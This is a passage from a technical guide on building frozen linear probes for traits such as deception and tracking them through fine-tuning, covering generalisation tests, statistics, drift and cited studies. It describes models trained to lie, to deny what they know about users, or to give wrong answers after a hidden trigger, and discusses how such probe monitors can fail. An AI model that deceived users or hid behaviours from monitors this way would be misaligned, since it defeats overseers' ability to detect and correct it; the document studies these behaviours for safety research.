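The two rules give different probes when the noise in one coordinate is correlated with the noise in another. Suppose h₁ is a signal (+1 or −1, by class) plus random noise, and h₂ is the same noise alone. The noise averages out of both means, so the difference of means is (2, 0) and the probe gives h₂ no weight. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the AUROC is about 0.68. Logistic regression finds a multiple of (1, −1), which subtracts the noise and leaves the signal, for an AUROC of 1.

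If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ, logistic regression with plenty of data approaches the direction Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀). This is the difference-of-means direction when the variance is the same in every direction. For balanced classes, the logistic weights shrink towards (m₁ − m₀)/(4λ) as the penalty strength λ grows, so a heavily penalised logistic probe is nearly a difference-of-means probe.

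Logistic regression usually separates the starting model's examples better, but it can be more fragile during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning tripled h₂ in the example, the logistic probe's AUROC would fall from 1 to about 0.59, while the other probe's would stay at 0.68. Experiments are needed to determine whether real fine-tuning does this often enough to matter. Freezing both probes has little downside if the researcher names the main one in advance.

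A third rule uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Kumar found that probes restricted to the first such direction had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, and concluded that no single direction captures deception. But Kumar's full logistic probes also score along a single direction, w, and were nearly perfect on the same kind of data, so the result shows only that the direction of greatest variation is a poor probe.

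The smallest probes are built from a single question. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried asking the model whether it was being deceptive and subtracting the activation for "No" from the activation for "Yes". According to von Klinski and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill's team then reversed this direction because that worked better in their tests. A probe isn't ready to freeze if its better sign depends on the test set, as it did here. In von Klinski and colleagues' main persona test, the reversed probe had an AUROC of 0.196, so the original sign would have done better.

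### Tests the probe should pass

Testing a probe on new topics isn't enough if the template stays the same. In *Rift* (2026), a probe fitted to lies about geography on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the examples shared a template, and the probe may have learned the template. A researcher can hold out whole template families, and can also fit the probe on one way of eliciting lies and test it on another.

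The next step is data from a new source. Kumar made this comparison with three datasets: answers under honest or deceptive instructions, role-play scenarios, and cases from the MASK benchmark in which an answer contradicts the model's apparent belief. For the largest Gemma model, the AUROCs were:

| Fitted on | Tested on instructions | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
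| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

The instruction probe was perfect on its own data, yet on MASK it ranked a deceptive answer below an honest one about 85% of the time. Refitting at the layer that suited the target dataset didn't help on average. A researcher who sees such results can broaden the fitting data and start again, or freeze the probe and make a narrower claim about it, for example that it detects instructions to deceive.

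A text-only baseline should accompany these tests. Kumar's word-counting classifier scored close to 0.5, so vocabulary alone didn't reveal the labels. But the probe could still have been detecting the system prompt through its effect on later activations. Kumar checked this using the 29 to 41% of supposedly deceptive examples in which the model had answered correctly despite its instructions. The probe separated these from honest examples as well as it did successful lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 or higher in both cases, so it was probably detecting the instruction, or at most an intention to follow it.

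Shuffled labels show how well the procedure does when there is nothing to find. With n₁ positive and n₀ negative test examples, the AUROC of a meaningless score has a standard deviation of about

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12 n₁n₀)]

A probe that performs at chance has an expected AUROC of 0.5. With 100 test examples of each kind, the standard deviation is 0.041, so values between 0.42 and 0.58 are unremarkable. With 16 of each, it is 0.10, and even an AUROC of 0.70 could be due to chance. These ranges apply to a single probe. If the researcher tried sixty layers and reported the best test result, then each time the labels are shuffled to estimate chance performance, the same search over layers must be repeated.

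The researcher also draws many random vectors w and counts how many separate the classes as well as the fitted probe does. If a sizable share of them do, the classes probably differ in something broad, such as length or format.

The comparison with chance has to suit the question. Kumar randomly flipped the signs of vectors that recorded the difference between deceptive and honest activations, and found no main direction along which the real vectors varied more than the flipped ones. But if the flips applied to whole vectors, this result was almost guaranteed, because a vector and its negative contribute equally to the spread around zero. Held-out AUROC is more useful to compare with chance.

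Passing all these tests still doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. That takes an intervention such as activation steering.

### How far deception probes generalise

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes for Llama 3.3 70B are a useful case because several groups have re-tested them. Besides the instruction pairs, the researchers built a fitting set from short role-play scenarios in which a character has a concrete reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone. Their tests included further role-play and the deliberately wrong answers described earlier. Kumar cites an AUROC of 0.999 from this work, and Cooney and colleagues cite a recall (the share of deceptive responses caught) of at least 96% at a cutoff that allows 1% false positives.

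When Cooney and colleagues replicated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the cutoff. Correcting it reduced recall to 73.2%. AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff, so a high AUROC doesn't rule out this kind of error. Cutoffs for such low false-positive rates are also imprecise. With 1,000 ordinary responses, ten of them determine a 1% cutoff, and the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.

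The role-play data produced a more robust probe than the instruction pairs did. In von Klinski and colleagues' tests, its AUROC was 0.941 when true and false answers had different system prompts and 0.819 when they shared one. The instruction-pair probe scored below chance when the prompt was shared. The role-play probe still failed the obedience test, with an AUROC of 0.393.

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests generalisation on a larger scale. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models in seven settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) explains that the settings differ in what the lie is about and why the model tells it. In one, a prompt tells the model to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, developers have trained a model to know the user's gender and keep it secret. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a third, in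 which models are fine-tuned to give wrong answers to true-or-false questions only after a trigger, such as a formal greeting.

Kretschmar and colleagues tested three probes in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026). They fitted the first to instruction pairs. For the second, they asked the model whether its last response was deceptive and read the activations at a prefilled "No". They fitted the third to the benchmark as an upper bound. In a setting built from questions about hazardous knowledge, where the truth depends on what the model knows, only the upper-bound probe detected the lies. The activations therefore contained a usable signal that the other two probes missed. A language model that read the transcripts was the strongest detector overall, but it also failed in this setting.

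Cooney and colleagues report that both probes and a classifier based on the model's output probabilities performed near chance in many of the benchmark's settings. They also found wrong labels in the settings that pressure a model with harmful requests, so labelling errors may explain some of the failures. Even so, a probe that works on instructed lies needs separate evidence before anyone uses it to track lying learned in training.

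### A model known to have the trait

The most direct evidence is a positive control. The researcher fine-tunes a copy of the starting model until it clearly has the trait, applies the probe unchanged, and checks that the copy scores higher than the original. Because any fine-tuning can shift scores, the test also needs questions on which the copy should behave normally. For models trained to hide that they know the user's gender, Cooney and colleagues wrote 78 questions about gender and 80 control questions about topics such as age or hair colour.

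It is hard to confirm that the copy has the trait. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might believe it, or might repeat the sentence without any belief, and neither would count as lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such published models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

They built 13 better controls from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. For each control, they wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected answers to about 2,000 generated questions under that prompt, and had another model edit the answers for consistency. They then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the edited answers. These models reason openly about the hidden behaviour before they answer, but deny it in the answer. One wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female, used feminine grammar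 in a French translation, and then told the user it had no information about their gender.

Detectors that had worked on prompted lies did much worse on these models. For the two activation probes and the probability-based classifier, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. The probe fitted with the "Did you lie?" question did best of the three. A judge that read the model's reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning.

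This test is demanding, and a probe might fail it because the control is faulty. But if a frozen probe can't detect a trait that was deliberately trained in, a flat score during ordinary fine-tuning would give little reassurance.

### Numerical noise

The same model can give slightly different activations on the same text. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the batch size (the number of texts processed together). The differences can be larger in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, because its rounding is much coarser than in 32-bit arithmetic.

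Khatri measured the effect on 768 probes for sentiment and spam, using three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, three batch sizes and three number formats. When the probes read the last token of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. Generated text was less stable. With bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and in 25% of cases the two runs differed by the twentieth token. The table gives the percentage of individual yes-or-no verdicts that changed between two runs, pooled over formats and batch sizes.

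| Token read | All examples | Same text in both runs | Different text |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 5th generated | 0.87 | 0.12 | 3.75 |
| 10th generated | 1.64 | 0.13 | 7.48 |
| 20th generated | 2.76 | 0.15 | 12.87 |

Almost all the instability came from changes in the text. AUROC moved by no more than 0.05 percentage points. Gains and losses in accuracy largely cancelled, so the overall accuracy figure hid most of the changed verdicts. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts. One of the models produced invalid numbers in the 16-bit format float16, and Khatri had to discard those runs.

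These results are reassuring for comparisons between checkpoints, but the tasks were easy and the batches small. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since they run at low false-positive rates on harder examples. A researcher can remove most of the problem by passing the same stored texts through every checkpoint. If the study needs fresh answers from each checkpoint, the researcher can run the starting model twice with different batch sizes to measure how much the readings vary without any training.

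### What to freeze

Before fine-tuning starts, the researcher should save a dated copy of the following:

- The weights w, including their sign.
- The offset b.
- The standardisation statistics μ and σ, and any other rescaling.
- The layer, and the exact point in it where the code records the activation.
- The token rule, including which tokens it skips and whether it averages activations, scores or probabilities.
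- The chat template, which is the layout and markers placed around each turn, and any system prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues raised one probe's AUROC on their persona data from 0.628 to 0.899 by fitting it to the same statements in chat layout and reading the end-of-turn marker.
- The cutoff, with the code and the ordinary responses used to set it.
- The numerical precision, batch size, software versions and type of processor.
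- The evaluation set, with its labels and, where the texts are fixed, the exact completions.
- The planned analysis: which probe is the main one, which checkpoints to compare, how large a change would count, and what result would lead the researcher to stop trusting the probe.

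## Reading the probe while the model is fine-tuned

The researcher saves the probe, its cutoff and its evaluation texts before fine-tuning starts. At each checkpoint, the researcher runs the same texts and prompts through the model and compares the scores with the starting model's. The average score can change because the model writes different text or because it represents the same text differently. It can also change by chance, or because almost any fine-tuning would change it.

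### Setting up the measurements

The baseline is the starting model's probe scores on all the inputs that will be used to test later checkpoints. It should include scores for two sets of answers that the model generates to the same prompts with different random seeds, to show how much sampling alone changes the average score.

Fine-tuning often changes a model most near the start, so checkpoints should be closer together there. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) uses eight per model, at steps 0, 500, 1,500, 3,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 and at the end of training. If training has several stages, there should be checkpoints within them as well as at the end of each. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed OLMo-2-7B through supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, and two later stages. In 400 trials of their recall task, its errors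 fell from 194 to 58 during the first stage, and only to 48 over the other two. Probe accuracy also jumped in the first stage and then levelled off. The public checkpoints don't show when in the first stage these changes happened.

Probe readings may need to be spaced more evenly during reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that training on mathematical reasoning changed activations slightly and gradually, mostly in late layers. The measurements came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Unlike a frozen probe, each autoencoder was trained on activations pooled from the starting model and all the checkpoints. Pooling makes the autoencoders suit the later models, but they cannot be trained until reinforcement learning is over, and their readings of an early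 checkpoint depend partly on later ones.

The evaluation set has to stay the same throughout fine-tuning. It consists of fixed texts with known labels, which show whether the probe still ranks examples correctly, and prompts that each checkpoint answers afresh with the same sampling settings. Plotting positive and negative examples separately helps. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, where the probe's score was part of the training objective, a frozen probe's average score fell on both harmful and benign completions. A plot of only the harmful ones could have made this look like an improvement.

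The prompt layout has to stay the same too. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on telling human writing from AI writing. Laubrock gave both versions the same plain prompt and treated any comparison between a plain prompt and a chat prompt as confounded.

The set should also contain more than one kind of text. In a later experiment, Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it began rating AI messages as less AI-like than human ones. The experiment measured the model's answers, not probe scores, but a probe study limited to one kind of text could also get the direction of a change wrong.

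### The control run and repeated seeds

A control run uses the same starting model, number of steps and learning rate, but neutral data. If the dishonesty score rises by 0.8 in the run under study and by 0.5 in the control, only 0.3 of the rise is specific to the data.

*Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a control can matter. The researchers trained models on invented documents about a company and its AI assistant, then used direct questions to measure the probability the models assigned to both being real. A control model received the same later training, but with ordinary web text of the same length in place of each invented document. It assigned a probability of 53%, despite having never been trained on text about the company or assistant, compared with 94 to 95% for the models trained on the documents. The unmodified public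 model had assigned only 25% in the main experiments, so using it as the baseline would have greatly overstated the documents' effect.

Laubrock's fine-tuning experiment used a tighter control, with all five runs sharing the same 20,000 conversations and differing only in a small set of added judgments. This works well when the data of interest is a small part of the training mixture.

The researcher should also repeat each run with several random seeds, because the same recipe can produce somewhat different models. If R runs all use the same n prompts, the standard error of the average change in score is roughly

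√(σ²ᵣᵤₙ/R + σ²ₚᵣₒₘₚₜ/n)

where σᵣᵤₙ is the standard deviation of the change between runs and σₚᵣₒₘₚₜ is its standard deviation between prompts. As an invented example, suppose these are 0.3 and 2, with three runs and 400 prompts. The standard error is √(0.03 + 0.01) = 0.2. A researcher who ignored the runs would report 0.1, which is half the correct figure. Doubling the number of prompts reduces the standard error only to 0.19, while doubling the number of runs reduces it to 0.16. With so few runs the estimate of σᵣᵤₙ is itself rough, so the interval should be wider than the usual two standard errors on each side.

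Bootstrapping is the common way to compute the part of the interval that comes from prompts. The researcher draws prompts at random with replacement, recomputes the change, repeats this a thousand times or more, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of results. Laubrock drew whole groups, each containing a human text and every AI text derived from it, because texts in a group aren't independent. Each draw used the same groups for both checkpoints, so differences in difficulty between texts largely cancelled. Intervals computed this way don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. Ravulapalli and Chadha note this limit for one of their own intervals, which they computed by resampling test episodes from a single model seed.

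### Four readings

A change in the probe's score can have two sources, even when it is larger than the control's and consistent across seeds. The fine-tuned model may write different text, and it may compute different activations from the same text. A researcher can separate these effects by saving answers from both the starting model and the fine-tuned one, then passing each set through both models.

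The researcher places the saved answer after its prompt, runs the model over the whole sequence once without generating anything new, and records the activations. It is best to save the answer as tokens, because converting them to text and back can split the words differently. If the model was fine-tuned with LoRA, switching off the added weights restores the starting model, so the researcher doesn't need to load it separately.

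Suppose a frozen dishonesty probe gives these mean scores, which are invented:

| | Passed through the starting model | Passed through the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the starting model | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Text from the new model | 0.2 | 0.9 |

An ordinary before-and-after comparison uses only −1.0 and 0.9, a change of 1.9. The other two readings divide it:

text: 0.2 − (−1.0) = 1.2

representation: −0.4 − (−1.0) = 0.6

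interaction: 1.9 − 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.1

Most of the rise in the probe's score comes from the change in the text the model writes. The interaction is the part of the rise that remains after subtracting the separate effects of changing the text and changing the model. Changing the model raises the score by 0.6 on the old text and by 0.7 on the new text, so the interaction is 0.1.

For a linear probe, the representation effect equals w · d, where d is the average change in the model's activations on the old text. If fine-tuning shifted every activation by the same vector, the effect would be the same on both texts and the interaction would be zero. A large interaction therefore means the shift depends on the text. The same split works for any score that is a weighted sum of activations, including a projection onto a persona vector, a direction associated with a character trait.

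Some researchers may prefer two parts to three. They can average the text effect across the two models (1.2 and 1.3) and the representation effect across the two texts (0.6 and 0.7). This gives 1.25 for text and 0.65 for representation, which add up to 1.9. This split is simpler but hides the interaction, so the results should still include the four original readings.

### Which reading to use

One can test whether the model's writing has changed by running text from before and after fine-tuning through the starting model and comparing the probe's readings. The probe was fitted to that model, so drift can't affect the result. But the starting model receives only the words. If the fine-tuned model deceives people in text that reads as honest, the starting model may well process that text as honest.

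The old text is better for testing whether the new model represents things differently, because both models process the same words. A higher score could mean that the model now has more of the property the probe measures, or that its activations have drifted in a way that makes the fixed probe inaccurate.

Both comparisons involve running a model on text it didn't write and to which it may assign low probability. A probe can respond to how likely a text is as well as to dishonesty, so the cross-readings need a check for the effect of likelihood. One option is to also run both models on answers written by a third model.

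The probe's reading of the new model on its own text is what a monitor on the finished model would report. It is also the only one of the four readings that combines the new model's activations with an answer that model generated, so a study of learned deception needs it. But this reading alone can't show where a change came from.

The choice of tokens that the probe reads also matters here. Laubrock swapped internal states between checkpoints of two models to find which states carried a change in the models' judgments of authorship. From the middle layers on, the states at tokens after the text carried the change, not those at the text's own tokens. A probe that averages over the text could therefore give the same reading before and after training even though the model has begun to use the text differently. A second frozen probe, fitted at the question or the start of the answer, would help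 detect that difference.

### Truth probes in the grafting study

Nutter and colleagues used frozen probes to look for a side effect of synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers train a model on invented documents so that it treats what they describe as true. They suspected that the model would also begin to treat unrelated made-up things as real.

They compared two methods. One trains the finished assistant directly on the documents. The other, which they call grafting, trains the earlier base model on them and adds the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant:

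grafted model = finished assistant + (trained base model − base model)

For each method, they trained versions of Qwen3-14B to show one of four behaviours, such as promoting itself or putting animal welfare first, with about 40,000 documents for each behaviour.

The researchers trained the probes on activations from the unmodified assistant. They collected 1,600 statements, half true and half false, about cities, general facts, number comparisons and Spanish–English translations. They recorded the activations at each statement's last token and fitted a logistic regression at every layer at least 40% of the way through the model. They kept the layers whose probes reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the fitting data.

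Performance on the fitting data is a weak test, and this rule kept all 25 of the 41 layers that were deep enough to qualify. A better test was to fit the probes on three of the topics and apply them to the fourth. The average AUROC was 0.947, although the worst single result was 0.615.

The researchers then applied the probes unchanged to statements about 50 real entities, such as penicillin, and 47 made-up ones, such as Orrenhaus Labs. For each entity, two statements affirmed that it existed and two denied it, and the researchers reversed the scores for the denials. This is a sensible precaution for a frozen probe, because if training made every statement score as truer, two of the four results would rise and two would fall, so the average would change little.

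The models all read the same fixed statements, so differences in what they wrote couldn't affect the scores. Separation was the average probability of being real that the probe gave to real entities minus the average it gave to made-up ones. It fell from 30.0 points in the unmodified model to 9.7 after direct training, but only to 18.6 after grafting.

### Probe scores and direct questions

For its main measure, the study gave the model questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words, without using probes. The table shows both this measure and the probe results. The question results are for a subsample of 125 entities, and the separations for the full set are within two points of those for the subsample.

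| | Unmodified | Direct training | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: real entities | 76% | 60% | 67% |
| Probe: made-up entities | 45% | 50% | 48% |
| Probe: separation | 30.0 | 9.7 | 18.6 |
| Questions: real entities | 91.3% | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Questions: made-up entities | 5.7% | 60.1% | 22.8% |
| Questions: separation | 85.6 | 31.5 | 68.0 |

The two measures rank the models in the same order, which Nutter and colleagues take as corroboration, but the changes behind the rankings differ. In their answers to the questions, the models still treated real entities as real but began to treat made-up ones as real too. The probe readings changed mostly because real entities scored lower. Scores for real and made-up entities moved towards each other, as they would if the probe were simply losing its signal.

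Neither measure is an ideal standard for judging the other. The researchers kept only questions on which the unmodified model separated real from made-up entities by more than 50 points, so that model's score is high partly because of how the questions were selected. For four of the seven questions they kept, the two answer words together usually had less than 5% of the probability. To check whether this mattered, they sampled complete answers and had another model grade them. The separations were generally larger, but grafting still did better than direct training.

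### Checking the probes on known facts

In the study's appendix, Nutter and colleagues tested whether the probes still worked on the new models by applying them to true and false statements about unrelated facts, where the labels shouldn't have changed. Without any chat formatting, the AUROC was 1.000 for the unmodified model, 0.991 after grafting and about 0.98 after direct training. They conclude that the probes retained their accuracy.

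That is less clear when the statements are inside a chat. AUROC also understates losses near its maximum, so it helps to convert it to the measure Laubrock uses,

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If the two classes have normally distributed scores with equal spread, d′ is the distance between their means in standard deviations. The table applies this formula to the appendix's average AUROCs, so the d′ values are approximate. The facts appeared in a chat without a system prompt, and the entity results rank real entities above both made-up ones and famous fictional ones, such as Harry Potter.

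| | Unmodified | Grafting | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts, AUROC | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.899 |
| Known facts, d′ | 2.85 | 2.31 | 1.80 |
| Entities, AUROC | 0.844 | 0.753 | 0.649 |
| Entities, d′ | 1.43 | 0.97 | 0.54 |

After direct training, d′ was 37% lower on known facts and 62% lower on entities. If the probes had weakened equally on both, d′ for the entities would have fallen to about 0.90, but it fell to 0.54. So part of the apparent loss of belief probably comes from weaker probes, and part seems specific to the entities. As a control, fine-tuning the model on neutral documents and reading it with the same probes would help show how much of either loss comes from fine-tuning in general.

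Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the gap between the methods. The researchers repeated the training with three seeds for one behaviour. The AUROC on known facts in a chat ranged from 0.827 to 0.842 after direct training and from 0.924 to 0.926 after grafting.

The width of the interval for the entity results depends on whether entities or behaviours are treated as the sample. For direct training, the study resampled entities and reports a 95% interval of 0.64 to 0.66. The AUROCs for the four behaviours ranged from 0.618 to 0.682, and treating the behaviours as a sample of four gives a wider interval of about 0.60 to 0.70. The same calculation for grafting gives 0.70 to 0.81. These last two intervals touch, but grafting had a higher AUROC for every behaviour, by 0.091 to 0.114. An interval for the paired difference is about 0.09 to 0.12, so the evidence for grafting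 is much stronger than the separate intervals suggest.

The choice of statistic also affects the conclusion. In Llama-3.3-70B, direct training cut the probe's separation from 28.6 points to 11.1, but the AUROC for entities fell only from 0.843 to 0.819, because the scores moved closer together while staying in nearly the same order. Reporting only the separation would make it look as if the model had lost most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, while the AUROC by itself would hide most of the change.

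A frozen probe's AUROC can also rise above its baseline. Nutter and colleagues used a second round of supervised fine-tuning to teach the Qwen models to hide their behaviours. Afterwards, the entity AUROC was about 0.91 for both methods, compared with 0.844 for the unmodified model. Separation on the next-word questions fell from 86 points to 56 after direct training and 60 after grafting. Sampled answers gave 91 and 93, close to the unmodified model's 95, so the low next-word figures were probably misleading in this case.

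## How fine-tuning can make a frozen probe misread

A frozen probe reads correctly only while the model's activations stay arranged roughly as they were when the researcher fitted the probe. Fine-tuning can shift the activations of both classes together, rotate the direction that separates the classes, or bring the classes closer together. A shift or a rotation makes the probe misread. When the classes move closer, its scores correctly reflect the smaller difference, but its AUROC falls as it would after a rotation.

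### Shift, rotation and weakening

Suppose that in the starting model a probe's scores average +2 for dishonest texts and −2 for honest ones. The scores in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff is 0. The class means are four standard deviations apart, so d′ is 4. Reversing the earlier formula for d′ gives

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The AUROC is 0.998, and with equal numbers of honest and dishonest texts, the probe classifies 97.7% correctly.

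If fine-tuning adds 3 to every score, the mean becomes +5 for dishonest texts and +1 for honest ones. The scores keep their order, so the AUROC doesn't change. But 84% of honest texts now score above 0, which cuts accuracy to about 58%. Bottman and Oblomkov found this pattern in their bluffing models. Subtracting 3 would cut accuracy by the same amount, but the probe would then miss 84% of the dishonest texts.

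To see how a rotation affects a frozen probe, suppose activations have two coordinates and equal noise in every direction. The class means start at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the probe reads the first coordinate. A rotation of 60 degrees moves the means to (1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73). They are still 4 apart, so a probe refit along the line between them has an AUROC of 0.998. In the first coordinate they are only 2 apart, so the frozen probe's AUROC falls to 0.92. In general, after a rotation by an angle θ, the distance between the means along the frozen probe's direction is cos θ times the original distance.

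If fine-tuning instead halves the distance, the means move to (1, 0) and (−1, 0). No linear probe can then do better than 0.92.

| Change | Frozen AUROC | Refit AUROC | Frozen accuracy at the old cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.998 | 97.7% |
| Both classes shift by 3 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 58% |
| Direction rotates by 60° | 0.92 | 0.998 | 84% |
| Separation halves | 0.92 | 0.92 | 84% |

The frozen probe gives the same two figures for the rotation and the halved separation, so a researcher with only that probe couldn't tell which had occurred. The refit AUROC alone would show neither the shift nor the rotation.

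Small rotations barely lower the frozen probe's AUROC in this example. It is still 0.993 after 30 degrees and 0.977 after 45, but it drops to 0.77 at 75 degrees and 0.5 at 90. A 30-degree rotation lowers AUROC more for a probe that starts with less separation, for example from 0.90 to 0.87.

Fine-tuning can also make the activations larger. If every activation doubled, the AUROC and the accuracy at a cutoff of 0 would stay the same, but an average score of 2 for dishonest texts would rise to 4. Someone who plotted only that average might conclude that the model had become more dishonest.

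### The refit probe as a companion

These cases suggest comparing the frozen probe with a refit one at each checkpoint. The researcher runs the original fitting texts through the model at that checkpoint, fits a new probe at the same layer with the same settings, and tests both probes on the same held-out texts.

If the AUROCs of the frozen and refit probes both hold steady and only accuracy at the old cutoff falls, the classes have shifted together. The frozen probe still ranks texts as well as before, but its cutoff no longer works. If only the frozen probe's AUROC falls, the separating direction has moved, and the frozen scores are no longer comparable with earlier ones. If both AUROCs fall by the same amount, the old direction still separates the classes as well as any other, but the model separates them less at that layer.

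Often both fall, but the frozen one falls further. If the two probes start with the same separation, d′₀, the loss splits into two factors:

d′frozen/d′₀ = (d′refit/d′₀) × (d′frozen/d′refit)

The first factor is the change in the separation available to a linear probe. The second is the share of that separation the old direction captures. If fine-tuning halved the separation and rotated its direction by 60 degrees, both factors would be 0.5. The frozen probe would keep a quarter of its d′ and have an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.92 for a refit probe.

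A gap can open between the probes even if the frozen one hasn't got worse. Suppose the means move from (2, 0) and (−2, 0) to (2, 1.4) and (−2, −1.4). The direction between them has rotated by 35 degrees, and the frozen probe captures only 82% of the new separation. But its scores haven't changed, because fine-tuning only added a difference in a coordinate it doesn't use. The researcher therefore has to compare each probe's result with its starting value as well as with the other probe's result.

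If the held-out texts are easy to classify, the AUROC can hide a loss of separation between the classes. When d′ falls from 6 to 4, a third of the separation disappears, but the AUROC falls only from 0.99999 to 0.998. The held-out texts should therefore include examples hard enough to keep the AUROC well below 1. It also helps to refit the probe on the starting model with a different sample of texts, to see how much two probes differ when the model hasn't changed.

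A refit probe can't show whether a common shift is drift or a real change in the property. The researcher needs the control run on neutral data to distinguish them. But refitting at the same layers would help explain why Nutter and colleagues' frozen probes did worse on known facts after direct training. It would show whether the truth direction had moved or true and false statements had become harder to separate.

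### Four base models and their successors

Tsatsos ran both kinds of probe on models that had been trained much further. The study started from four base models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B) and used two successors of each. One was the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1.

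Tsatsos fitted the probes to detect harmful requests in XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Both kinds contain alarming words. For example, one prompt is about killing a Python process and another is about killing a person. The prompts form eight groups, each pairing a type of safe prompt with its unsafe counterpart. Tsatsos held out one group at a time and used the other seven to choose the layer and fit the probe.

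To measure rotation, Tsatsos first divided each activation coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model. Tsatsos then took the difference between the mean activations on unsafe and safe prompts in each model, and computed the angle between the base model's difference and the successor's. Without the scaling, a few very large coordinates dominate the result, and the cosine of the angle for a single pair of models varied from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which group was held out.

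| Base model | AUROC on the base | Distilled: change in AUROC | Distilled: rotation | Instruction-tuned: change in AUROC | Instruction-tuned: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

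The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC, partly because the successors separated the classes better than the base models did. A probe fitted to a successor always had a higher AUROC on that successor than the base model's probe had on the base model, by 0.003 to 0.052. The frozen probe did worse on the successor than the successor's own probe in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. For the distilled Llama model, the formula above gives an 11% increase in separation. The old direction captured about 86% of the new total, for a net loss of about 5% of d′. The changes in the table are therefore small partly because the better separation offset the loss from rotation.

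The frozen probes also lost less separation than the angles predict. If noise were equal in every direction, the rotations in the distilled models would leave 82 to 86% of the successor's separation, but the probes kept 88 to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions the probe doesn't read. This is plausible but rests on four averages, and the instruction-tuned models show no consistent difference between predicted and retained separation.

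The safety direction didn't rotate unusually far either. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Under distillation, most rotated about as far as the safety direction, and the prompt-length direction rotated farther in every family. A 30-degree rotation therefore seems to be an ordinary result of this kind of distillation, and is weak evidence of how the training affected the model's handling of harmful requests.

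The results don't show that the probes lose nothing. The 95% intervals for the distilled models extend down to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that these intervals are too narrow because the eight rounds of fitting share most of their prompts. The agreement among four model families is stronger evidence than any one interval.

### What the transferred probes read

A probe can transfer well because it relies on a simple cue that fine-tuning doesn't change. Tsatsos therefore compared the probes with text-only classifiers. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier used counts of three- to five-character sequences and had an AUROC of 0.728. The four probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher on average, and they scored higher in every held-out group.

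For the second test, Tsatsos compared 655 toxic prompts with 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful, all from OR-Bench, a benchmark of unnecessary refusals. Neither the probes nor the text-only classifier was fitted on any of these prompts. The last column gives the share of benign prompts that each probe flagged on its base model, with the cutoff at 0.

| Base model | AUROC on the base | Distilled: change | Instruction-tuned: change | Benign prompts flagged |
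|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | −0.010 | +0.016 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | +0.042 | +0.024 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | +0.011 | +0.053 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | −0.015 | +0.011 | 29% |

The probes transferred here too, but they had less signal to begin with. The Llama probe scored only 0.03 above the text-only classifier's 0.640. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions on harmless topics, which suggests that much of what they detect is whether a request sounds dangerous. Later training unsurprisingly preserves such an obvious feature, but it might not preserve a subtler one as well, such as whether the model intends to deceive.

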